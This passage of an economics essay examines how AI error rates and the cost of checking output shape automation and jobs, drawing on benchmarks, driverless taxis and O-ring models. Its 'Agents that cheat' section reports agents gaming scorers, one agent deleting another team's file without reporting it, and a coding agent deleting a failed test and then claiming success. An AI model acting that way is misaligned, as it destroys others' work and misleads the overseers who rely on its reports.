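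The newest of these models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and their developers have since released several more generations. A later version of the paper tested 15 models and reached the same conclusion. So did Princeton's *Key Findings*, an update on the project's website that covers 24 months of models, which would take it to about early 2026. Evidence on the current generation is thinner. *DMAIC-Bench*, from October, found that GPT-6 Astra solved the same tasks on every attempt in one of the benchmark's three task groups. In one group, however, 11 of the 13 agents tested did not solve any task three times in a row.

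Rabanser and colleagues admit that they could be wrong. If the trend they found continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that unpredictable errors would stop mattering if there were few enough of them, and suggest that high-stakes work without supervision needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. (Where an employer can sensibly stop checking depends on the costs.)

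Another objection is that the measures deliberately leave out accuracy, so an agent that makes a fifth as many errors as its predecessor may get no credit for it. But judging by the invoice example, Rabanser and colleagues seem right to treat the nature of the errors as a separate problem. If the accuracy of the tool with random errors rose from 90% to 98%, human work would fall from 43 hours to 35, because someone would still have to look at every invoice. Making its errors predictable would reduce the work to 10 hours.

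### How often AI output is good enough to use

The broadest evidence on ordinary work comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They wrote roughly 12,000 examples of 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation does, and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 means the answer is just good enough and usable without edits.

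Across all the models, 60% of answers were good enough, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. The success rate at the lowest standard ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks that involve text. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

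Those figures come from the July revision. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* reported in April that the first version covered about 11,500 tasks and projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. The revision projects 88% to 97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because it assumes AI keeps improving as fast as it has in recent years.

They also found that models are only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to give a usable answer on a task that takes ten times as long. The same progress can therefore look fast or slow, depending on how it is measured. In their data, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. But doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two points, so four or five doublings a year raise the success rate on tasks of a given length by eight to ten points.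 The failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, going from 30% failures to 1% would take eleven to fourteen years. This extrapolation is crude, and the data end before the current models, but it shows how long models could be good enough most of the time before errors become rare.

The study has limits as evidence about reliability. It kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The raters judged whether an answer looked acceptable, but an answer that does can still contain an invented source. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, recalls that the consulting firm Deloitte delivered reports containing fabrications to clients in the Australian and Canadian governments. The study measured the quality of answers, not what employers do with them, so Axios went too far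 in taking it to mean that AI won't replace workers en masse. The July version warns of substantial effects on the labour market if companies adopt AI widely.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR's measure starts from the time a skilled person needs for a task. Its researchers fit a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success, and read off the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%. The choice makes an enormous difference:

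| Model | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

tdo (2025) quotes the GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform*. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks, so the two rows aren't perfectly comparable. It also corrected a mistake in its method in March. Cotra's 12-hour figure from that month, also for Opus 4.6, had an error range of 5 to 66 hours.

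Between these two models, the 50% length grew about sixfold, while the 80% length grew only two and a half times. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* called a divergence like this a break in the trend, because the two lengths had previously moved together. METR has written that the two trends are very similar and that it expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a length for 99% success. Estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and the estimate would be sensitive to a few faulty ones.

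Extending the fitted curves to 99% reliability gives a task length of about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and about 9 seconds for Opus 4.6. This is not good evidence that Opus 4.6, the newer model, was less dependable on short tasks. But the task length a model can handle at 50% reliability can increase greatly without increasing at all at the reliability an employer would need to stop checking the model's work. METR's best-known numbers don't show whether this has happened.

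The same caution applies to the working week that METR reported in November. If the length at 50% is still 5 to 14 times the length at 80%, a week at 50% would mean three to seven hours at 80%, but this is only a guess based on two older models. The title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of them, scoring philosophical arguments.

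Two statistical checks from this autumn support the trend in time horizons more than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

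Results from real workplaces are much less impressive than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two sets of estimates of how long a task models can complete with 80% success, one based on METR's tasks and the other on data OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from Naam's method, which uses a separate index of capability to extend METR's results to newer models. Most of METR's tasks are also self-contained and have a clear test of success, whereas real work depends on knowing the project and the people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six current models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

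### Agents that cheat

An ordinary mistake is easier to catch than a failure that an agent presents as a success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat: they satisfy the letter of a task, or fool whatever is scoring it, without properly doing the work. The test has 25 scenarios, and these are some of the results:

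| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

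A cheating rate of 0.8%, or one run in 125, is low enough for many purposes, but a company that starts a thousand runs a day would still have about eight cheating runs to find each day. Rates also differ between models, so no single figure describes AI. Two companies in the same business could need very different amounts of checking because they bought different models.

Coding agents cheat in real use as well as in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

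### Are people more reliable?

People make mistakes too, so a machine's reliability should be compared with that of the worker it would replace. Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, argues that we badly underrate how reliable people are. The US has about one traffic death for every 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes a hundred decisions a mile, that is one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions. A very good text-generating model of the time failed about three times in 100,000.

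Vance makes similar estimates for less dramatic work. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, and stories about an employee shouting racial slurs at a customer are rare. If one such incident a year reaches the news and nine others don't, a chatbot would have to be that offensive no more than once in 2.5 billion conversations to match the staff. Vance worked on an AI system for the company's drive-throughs, and people had to approve in advance every line it spoke.

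Readers of the essay pointed out that drivers don't make a hundred life-or-death decisions a mile, because they can correct most of their errors a moment later. Engineers have also spent a century designing roads and cars so that errors do less harm, and surgery kills far fewer patients than it used to because tools, training and procedures have improved. More generally, jobs have evolved around the mistakes that people typically make. A machine makes different mistakes, so it may do worse in a workplace that has safeguards against drowsiness and forgetfulness but none against invented facts.

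These replies weaken Vance's arithmetic more than the practical conclusion. The one-in-ten-billion figure measures the whole system of driver, car and road, so it isn't fair to compare it with the error rate of a model alone. But as another reader pointed out, it doesn't matter to an employer where people's reliability comes from. If the safeguards work for people and fail for the machine, replacing the people is still a bad idea. The employer could instead rebuild the job around the machine's mistakes, but that takes time and money.

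### Driverless taxis

Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and its cars could soon handle most traffic. But Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. For most of the years in between, an employee sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

The cars of those years were an extreme case of the tool that fails at random. Suppose a car needs a person to take over once in 10,000 miles. It drives 99.99% of miles without help, but the company saves no labour, because nobody knows which mile will go wrong and the person has about a second to react. The cars improved greatly during this period, but the number of people per car stayed at one.

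Proving that a car no longer needs its driver is also slow. If a fleet were as deadly as human drivers, with one death per 100 million miles, it would still have a 5% chance of going 300 million miles without one. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than people. A hundred cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take thirty years to cover that distance. Companies can learn faster from minor crashes and simulations, but those provide only indirect evidence about deaths.

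Waymo chose particular areas, mapped them in detail and kept its cars inside them instead of waiting for a car that could drive anywhere. This avoided many difficult cases. Its cars can also slow down or stop when they meet something they can't interpret, and request help from a person in a remote centre. Both measures turn unpredictable failures into cases that the company can recognise and hand over, as with the handwritten invoices.

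In 2023 Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3%, one assistant could in theory look after 33 cars, but several cars may need help at once, so the company had to keep some assistants free. Other staff clean, charge, repair and recover the cars. Even so, removing the driver cut the labour of watching over each car from one person to about a fifteenth of a person or less.

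Cruise also shows how much the severity of a failure matters. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over, which was meant to be the safe response. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a little over a year later.

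The effect of driverless taxis on drivers was still hard to see in 2025. Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week that spring, while Uber's customers were taking more than 30 million trips a day worldwide. At that scale, driverless taxis could have taken all their passengers from human drivers without visibly changing national employment figures. Autor's figures on taxi drivers stop in 2020, the year Waymo's public service began, so they can't be used to judge how drivers fare against driverless cars.

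Cheaper rides would probably attract more passengers, but the extra rides would help drivers only if people drove the cars. With one remote assistant for every 15 cars, passengers would have to take about 15 times as many rides for the remote centres to employ as many people as driving once did.

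## When an imperfect tool is cheaper than a person

A tool that is much less reliable than a person can still replace most of the labour in a task if someone can check its output quickly. A short model shows when this happens, and when an employer is better off accepting the mistakes.

### Three ways to get a task done

For a task that takes a person an hour, such as preparing a standard contract, an employer has three options. In manual work, a person does the task. In checked use, a person checks everything the tool produces and redoes the failures from scratch. In unchecked use, the tool's output goes straight to the customer.

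Four numbers decide which is cheapest. The manual time, h, is 60 minutes, and the checking cost, v, is 15 minutes. The success rate, q, is the share of cases that the tool gets right. The error cost, D, is the loss from one mistake that nobody catches, expressed in minutes of the worker's pay so that it has the same unit as labour. Assume for now that the tool is free, that people do the task perfectly and that a check finds every failure. (Real checkers miss some, which makes checking worth less than it is here.)

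| Option | Labour per case | Average loss from uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | h | 0 |
| Checked use | v + (1 − q)h | 0 |
| Unchecked use | 0 | (1 − q)D |

Checked use takes less labour than manual work if the success rate q is greater than v/h, which is 25% here. Even a tool that fails 70% of the time therefore saves labour, because each success saves 45 minutes and each failure wastes only 15. At a success rate of 60%, labour falls from 60 minutes to 39, a saving of about a third. It falls to 21 minutes at 90% and 15.6 minutes at 99%.

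The share of labour saved, s in the basic formula for employment, is q − v/h. At 90% success it is 65%. Employment would then fall by 41% if the demand elasticity were 0.5, and rise by 69% if it were 1.5.

OpenAI has studied something close to using AI with a person checking its work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave AI models tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks in the full collection take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compared the models' work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's at least as good in 47.6% of cases. As Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*, the paper found that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once an expert had reviewed the output and redone what failed, although OpenAI's announcement described such models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. That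 still saves 11% to 28% of the expert's time, with a 2025 model whose work often failed the review. Lijo calculates that, because the review takes time, even a perfect model could have made the work at most 3.6 times as fast.

### Where checking stops paying

A check takes 15 minutes (v) whether or not it finds an error. When it does find one, the employer pays for an hour of rework (h) instead of bearing the loss D. Checking therefore saves money only while (1 − q)(D − h) is greater than v, where q is the success rate. If an uncaught error costs 600 minutes of pay, checking stops saving money at a success rate of about 97.2%. If it costs 6,000 minutes of pay, the threshold is about 99.75%.

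Here is how much labour each case takes if the employer always picks the cheapest option:

| Success rate | Minutes of labour, error cost 600 | Minutes of labour, error cost 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 39 | 39 |
| 90% | 21 | 21 |
| 97% | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 98% | 0 | 16.2 |
| 99% | 0 | 15.6 |
| 99.8% | 0 | 0 |

As the tool improves, the labour needed falls towards the amount required for checking, then drops to zero. Suppose forty people did the work by hand and the amount of work stays the same. The employer needs 26 of them when the tool succeeds 60% of the time, 14 at 90% and about 11 at 97%. At 98%, if each error costs the employer as much as 600 minutes of labour, it needs none. The step from 97% to 98% removes as much labour as the whole improvement from 60% to 88%. Extrapolating from the earlier improvements would have predicted a loss of less than half a job.

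The employer gains almost nothing from the step that eliminates the last eleven jobs. At the threshold, checked use takes 16.7 minutes of labour per case, and unchecked use causes errors that cost the firm as much as that labour. The firm replaces wages with losses of the same size, which makes this step an extreme case of a "so-so" technology.

Slow checking doesn't necessarily make a job safer, because it can delay job losses and then make them happen all at once, with a less accurate tool. Suppose a check takes 55 minutes instead of 15, and an uncaught error costs 600. Checked use is then never the cheapest option, so the employer keeps everyone on manual work until the tool reaches 90% accuracy, then goes straight to unchecked use. With a 15-minute check, 65% of the labour would already have gone by that point, but unchecked use wouldn't have replaced the rest until the tool reached 97.2%.

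Checking time may fall to zero more gradually than the table suggests, because people can vary how thoroughly they check. In Lijo's model, the worker chooses how long to check, and each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that nobody caught. The best checking time is then about 19 minutes if 40% of drafts contain an error, 12 minutes if 10% do, 6 minutes if 3% do, and less than a minute if 1% do. Checking no longer saves time overall once the error rate falls to 0.85%, but by then workers would already be doing very little of it.

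Which version is more realistic depends on the task. An editor can skim a summary that is nearly always right, but someone checking a scan for tumours has to look at all of it, and that minimum brings back the sudden drop. Lijo's model also implies, oddly, that as long as people still check, a better tool doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach customers, because people respond by checking less.

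Employers also have to find out whether their tool has passed the threshold. Lijo calculates that an employer would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. The same reasoning gives 107 drafts for the 97.2% threshold and 1,185 for the 99.75% one. A tool that is only slightly better than the threshold will usually fail such a test, so a careful employer will keep its checkers for some time after it could have let them go. An overconfident employer will stop checking too early, which is the worse mistake. In Lijo's example, believing that a tool errs a tenth as often as it does can lose 33.5 minutes per case, counting the extra errors, while believing that it errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7.

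In *It's time to be right* (2026), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, expects errors to limit the use of AI agents more than lack of ability will. He sorts errors by frequency (1 − q in the model) and seriousness (D). Where errors are rare but serious, he thinks only experts who can review and debug the output will get much value from agents. That matches the right-hand column of the table, where an employer still needs a quarter of the original labour at 99% success.

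### The race between automating and verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around the cost of checking. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling very fast, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly or even rises, because it depends on human time and experience. In simplified form, their two costs are:

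cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

Doubling the computing power halves the first cost but doesn't change the second. The time it takes to learn an outcome can range from milliseconds, for some programming errors, to years, for an investment in a new company. Experience shortens this time because experts can often tell early how something will turn out. But if doubling someone's experience more than doubles their wage, verification becomes more expensive even though it is quicker.

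A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the human wage. It can afford to verify the result if this costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. These two conditions divide work into four regimes:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

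The Safe Industrial Zone corresponds to checked use. Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms deploy AI agents even though nobody can afford to verify their work. They are concerned about the harm to the economy, but this is also bad for anyone who hopes that errors will keep people employed. Once automation is cheap, work that is too expensive to verify provides no checking jobs, as in the example of the 55-minute check.

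Their map puts two different situations in the same "runaway" zone. A firm may skip verification because its tool almost never fails, or because the tool fails often but other people suffer the consequences. In the three-option model, the most an employer would pay for a check is (1 − q)(D − h), which shrinks as the tool improves, so a task can move into the zone just because the AI has become good at it. Catalini and colleagues recognise that better-behaved agents give firms less reason to verify, but they mention this only as a detail of the firm's decision.

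The cost of verification is also hard to translate into jobs. An investor who waits ten years for a result doesn't work on it for ten years. Catalini and colleagues count the wait because the person who approved the decision remains responsible for it throughout. That is a reasonable way to think about risk, but we can't use it to work out how many checkers a firm will hire. They also don't estimate the two cost curves from data. In *Import AI 447*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked many of the paper's ideas but suspected that some of its economic theory was there for show. The four regimes are useful for sorting tasks, but they don't show how many tasks belong in each.

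### Whether checking needs people

Both the argument from errors and the theory of Catalini and colleagues assume that a person has to do most of the checking. Employers have several ways to avoid this.

Automated tests are the most familiar way to reduce human checking. Suppose a tool has a success rate of 90%, and a test catches 80% of its failures without ever rejecting good work. Out of 100 cases, people redo the 8 that fail the test. Of the 92 that pass, 2 are wrong. This 2.2% error rate is low enough to skip human checking if the harm from an error is equivalent to 600 minutes of labour. Labour then falls from 21 minutes per case to 4.8, although the tool is no better. If the harm is equivalent to 6,000 minutes, people still have to check everything that passes, and labour only falls to 19.8 minutes. A decent test can therefore eliminate most of the checking jobs where errors are moderately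 harmful, but hardly any where they are very harmful.

Software already has many such tests, and Brooker lists others that his company is developing, along with programming tools that make whole classes of mistake impossible. Someone has to build and maintain these, but the same test can check thousands of cases. Tests are much harder to write for a contract or a marketing plan, because there may be no correct answer to compare it with.

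AI reviewers could do some of that work, but how much they help depends on whether different systems miss different errors. Suppose an AI reviewer misses a fifth of the tool's errors. If a second and a third reviewer each miss a random fifth, less than 1% of the errors get past all three. For a tool with a 90% success rate, this leaves errors in about 0.09% of the cases that pass, and an employer could stop human checking even if each error led to a loss of 6,000 minutes. If all three reviewers miss the same fifth, the error rate is 2.2%, the same as with one reviewer.

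Catalini and colleagues expect the reviewers to share blind spots because the systems are built in similar ways, and they warn that this will make firms falsely confident. This is plausible, but in their model they assume a large penalty for shared errors rather than measuring it.

Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs that another AI had written using figures from American companies' official filings. When the reviewer knew how often the writer made mistakes, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it that the writer made mistakes a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with an error. AI reviewers can evidently do well when they have a document to check against, but like people, they can become careless when they expect few mistakes.

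Judging overall quality is less clear-cut. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI grader to compare pieces of professional work. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). But we can infer little from this about whether the grader would notice an invented source or a wrong total.

Spot checks save labour and show whether the tool is still as reliable as the employer thinks. They are a poor way to protect customers, because a random check of one case in twenty catches only about one error in twenty. If all cases look alike, an employer that wants to catch errors should check all of them or none.

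The number of spot checks an employer needs barely depends on how many cases it handles. To confirm every month that its tool is above the 99.75% threshold, an employer with 10,000 cases a month and one with a million would each need about 1,185 checks. At 15 minutes per check, that is work for about two people, while checking every case would take about 16 people at the smaller employer and almost 1,600 at the larger. Spot checks therefore eliminate far more checking jobs at large employers, at least where the cases are similar enough for a sample to represent them. Catalini and colleagues think a shift from full checks to sampling is inevitable, because AI output can grow much faster than the supply of experts.

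Machine-checked proofs can save the most human time. A programmer specifies a property that a program must have, and an AI writes a mathematical proof that the program has it. A small, trusted piece of software then checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI tries again. In the model, neither checking nor redoing failures takes any human time.

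Proofs of this kind used to be slow and expensive. As recently as May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) described verified code as too costly for most software that people use. In September, Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) that its model Claude had written a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original proof had taken months to verify by hand. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker can verify the proofs without a human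 reading them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover particular test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of the computer. Within those limits, they rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of the programs' built-in checks. They don't guarantee that software does its job correctly, so a payroll program that never crashed but paid everyone the wrong amount could still pass.

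People still have to decide what to prove and whether the proof assumes too much. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, reviewed the assumptions behind an announced proof about SP1, a system for showing that a program has run correctly. The proof assumed, among other things, that the official description of a chip had been translated accurately and that certain tables were correct. Reviewing such assumptions takes considerable skill, but people do it once for each specification, not each time the program runs. If proofs become common, they will probably replace many checking jobs with a few demanding ones. So far this applies mainly to software and mathematics, because hardly any other work has a specification precise enough for a proof.

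### When someone else pays for the errors

In the model so far, the employer pays for every error it lets through. In practice the cost often falls on customers or the public. If the employer bears only part of the loss, it will compare the cost of checking with that part and ignore the rest. For an error that does 6,000 minutes' worth of damage, the thresholds become:

| Share of the loss that the employer bears | Success rate at which it stops checking |
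|---|---|
| 100% | 99.75% |
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 97.2% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 1% | It never checks |

In the last row, an uncaught error takes the employer no more time than redoing the task, so the employer has no reason to look for errors. The 2% row is almost as bad. With a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, skipping the check saves the employer 9 minutes per case but takes nearly ten hours of other people's time.

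A share as low as 2% is plausible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. Few people would go to a tribunal over such a sum. If only one in fifty affected customers does, the airline pays for about 2% of the damage.

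Customers can also punish a company by leaving, which makes it bear more of the cost of its mistakes. This works well for a restaurant but badly for a pension adviser, whose mistakes may not come to light for decades. Catalini and colleagues expect a market in which buyers can't tell carefully verified work from careless work, so the cheaper careless work wins. *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray's article about their research, observes that programmers can't keep up with reviewing AI-written code and that it often ships anyway.

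Catalini and colleagues conclude that spending on verification falls to the minimum when nobody makes firms pay for failures. They expect firms to keep hiring experts where failures are expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Their remedies include liability rules that make companies pay for the harm their AI does. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) summarises these remedies for a general audience.

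Stricter liability would protect some checking jobs, but only within a certain range of reliability. Raising the employer's share of the loss from 10% to 100% keeps people checking while the tool's success rate is between 97.2% and 99.75%. Below that range the employer would have checked anyway, and above it checking costs more than it saves even when the employer bears the full loss. Even within that range, liability gives employers a reason to catch errors by any means, so they may buy better tests or add AI reviewers before they hire anyone.

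A company that uses AI may also pass the risk of errors to someone else. Catalini and colleagues predict that AI companies will sell guaranteed results and compensate customers for failures, an arrangement they call "liability-as-a-service". They think a few large firms may dominate this business, because it takes a lot of capital and good records of past failures. To set a price, such a firm would need to know how often its AI fails, but it could learn this by checking samples of the AI's work. It could then pay for the remaining errors instead of preventing them, and would need far fewer checkers than its customers once employed.

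A law that requires a person to review every case rules out unchecked use, so labour can't fall below the amount needed for checking, however reliable the tool becomes. But the employer has an incentive to make each check as short as possible, and a thirty-second glance may satisfy the law.

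## Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

In many jobs, a mistake in one task can ruin the work done on the others. The calculations about checking left this out because they treated each task separately. A cook who gets every step right except the salt still spoils the soup, and a good legal argument is useless if the lawyer files it a day late. In such jobs, how well a tool does one task is a poor guide to what will happen to the worker.

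### Kremer's O-ring theory

The standard model of such work comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which takes its name from the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the seals called O-rings, malfunction. In the model, making a product takes n tasks. Each has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, after someone has done that task. A quality of 0.95 could describe a worker who always leaves a slight flaw, or one who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product. Leaving out the contribution of machinery, the expected value of the product is:

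expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

When the quality of a job's tasks multiplies together, small differences in quality become large ones. If all ten tasks in a job have a quality of 0.99, the finished product keeps about 90% of its value. If they all have a quality of 0.95, it keeps about 60%. Two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one, because adding more people doesn't make up for lower quality.

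Kremer used the model to explain why wages differ so much between countries and why the best workers tend to work together. It also applies to imperfect machines. Suppose a firm can have the last of ten tasks done by a tool with a quality of 0.90 or by a person with a quality of 0.99. If the other nine tasks have a quality of 0.99, choosing the person adds 8.2% of the product's full value. If the other nine have a quality of 0.80, it adds only 1.2%. The gain from choosing the person is therefore almost seven times as large for the more careful firm. Errors are expensive partly because they spoil good work done on the other tasks, so the same tool can be good enough for a careless firm but not for its best competitor.

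### What happens when a machine takes one of the tasks

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the same multiplication to the tasks of a single worker, who has a fixed amount of time to divide among them. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Her output is highest when she splits the day equally, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

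Now a machine of quality m takes over one task. The worker spends her whole day on the other and does it with a quality of 1, so output is m × 1 = m. Output was 0.25 before, so any machine with a quality above 0.25 raises it. A machine with a quality of 0.4 raises output by 60%, even though the worker did the same task with a quality of 0.5.

Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans connects it to Dario Amodei's May 2026 remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". For example, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend that time on strategy.

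For a job with n such tasks, of which machines take k, output rises if:

mᵏ > (n − k)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ÷ nⁿ

In a job with twenty tasks, the first machine needs to be only about 38% as good as the person at the task it takes over. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. If quality instead rises with the square root of time, the worker in the two-task job does each task with a quality of 0.71, and the machine has to beat 0.5. If extra time doesn't improve the remaining task at all, the machine has to be as good as the worker was. More time to prepare probably helps a negotiator, but a cashier who no longer stacks shelves doesn't scan groceries any better.

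A job with three tasks is enough to derive the paper's three results. The machines here have a quality of 0.5:

| Tasks done by machines | Quality of each task the worker keeps | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | none left | 0.125 |

A firm can't judge the tasks one by one, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. The first machine adds 0.088 to output, and the second, which is equally good, adds 0.125. The third halves output, because it replaces a person who by then does only that task and does it perfectly.

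Firms may also adopt automation in bundles, even when machines improve smoothly. Suppose each machine costs 0.1, in the same units as output. One machine adds only 0.088, so it isn't worth buying alone, but two add 0.213 and cost 0.2, so buying both is worthwhile. As machine quality rises, the firm buys none until quality reaches about 0.49, and then it buys two. Buying just one is never the best choice. A manager who tested a single machine would correctly conclude that it was unprofitable, but wouldn't discover that two together are profitable.

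Labour income can rise under partial automation, because the machines increase the value of the tasks that people still do. Those tasks become bottlenecks that limit the output of the whole job, so any improvement in them is worth more than before.

### When pay rises

Higher output doesn't automatically mean higher pay. The most a firm would pay a worker is the difference between what it can produce with her and what it can produce without her. In the two-task job before automation, that is the entire output of 0.25. Here is what it becomes once machines arrive, if they are free:

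| Quality of the machine | Most the firm would pay if machines can do only one task | Most the firm would pay if machines can do both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the middle column the worker is indispensable, and every improvement in the machine makes her more valuable. In the last column the firm could produce m × m without her, so the most it would pay her is m − m². That never exceeds the original 0.25, and it falls towards zero as the machine approaches perfection. At a machine quality of 0.8, output is the same in both columns, but her pay differs because it depends on what the firm could do if she left.

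If machines cost money, the worker is in a somewhat stronger position, because keeping her saves the firm the price of the second machine. At a quality of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 per machine, the firm would pay her at most 0.35, even if machines can do both tasks. This fits Gans's caution that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible.

These figures are upper limits, and workers may get much less, especially if many other people can do the remaining task, as happened to taxi drivers. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, which models automation over the business cycle, argues that the mere threat of automation weakens workers in wage negotiations. If so, pay could stop rising before a machine takes over the last task.

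Models of the whole economy, such as Growiec's and GATE, contain the same reversal. In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) calculates that once computers can do every task, an extra worker is worth only the computing power her work saves. That amount stays constant however much the economy grows. This economy still has plenty of work, but it no longer matters whether people do it.

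### Do exposure figures overstate job loss?

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. They are right about what happens inside a job, but that doesn't mean fewer jobs will disappear.

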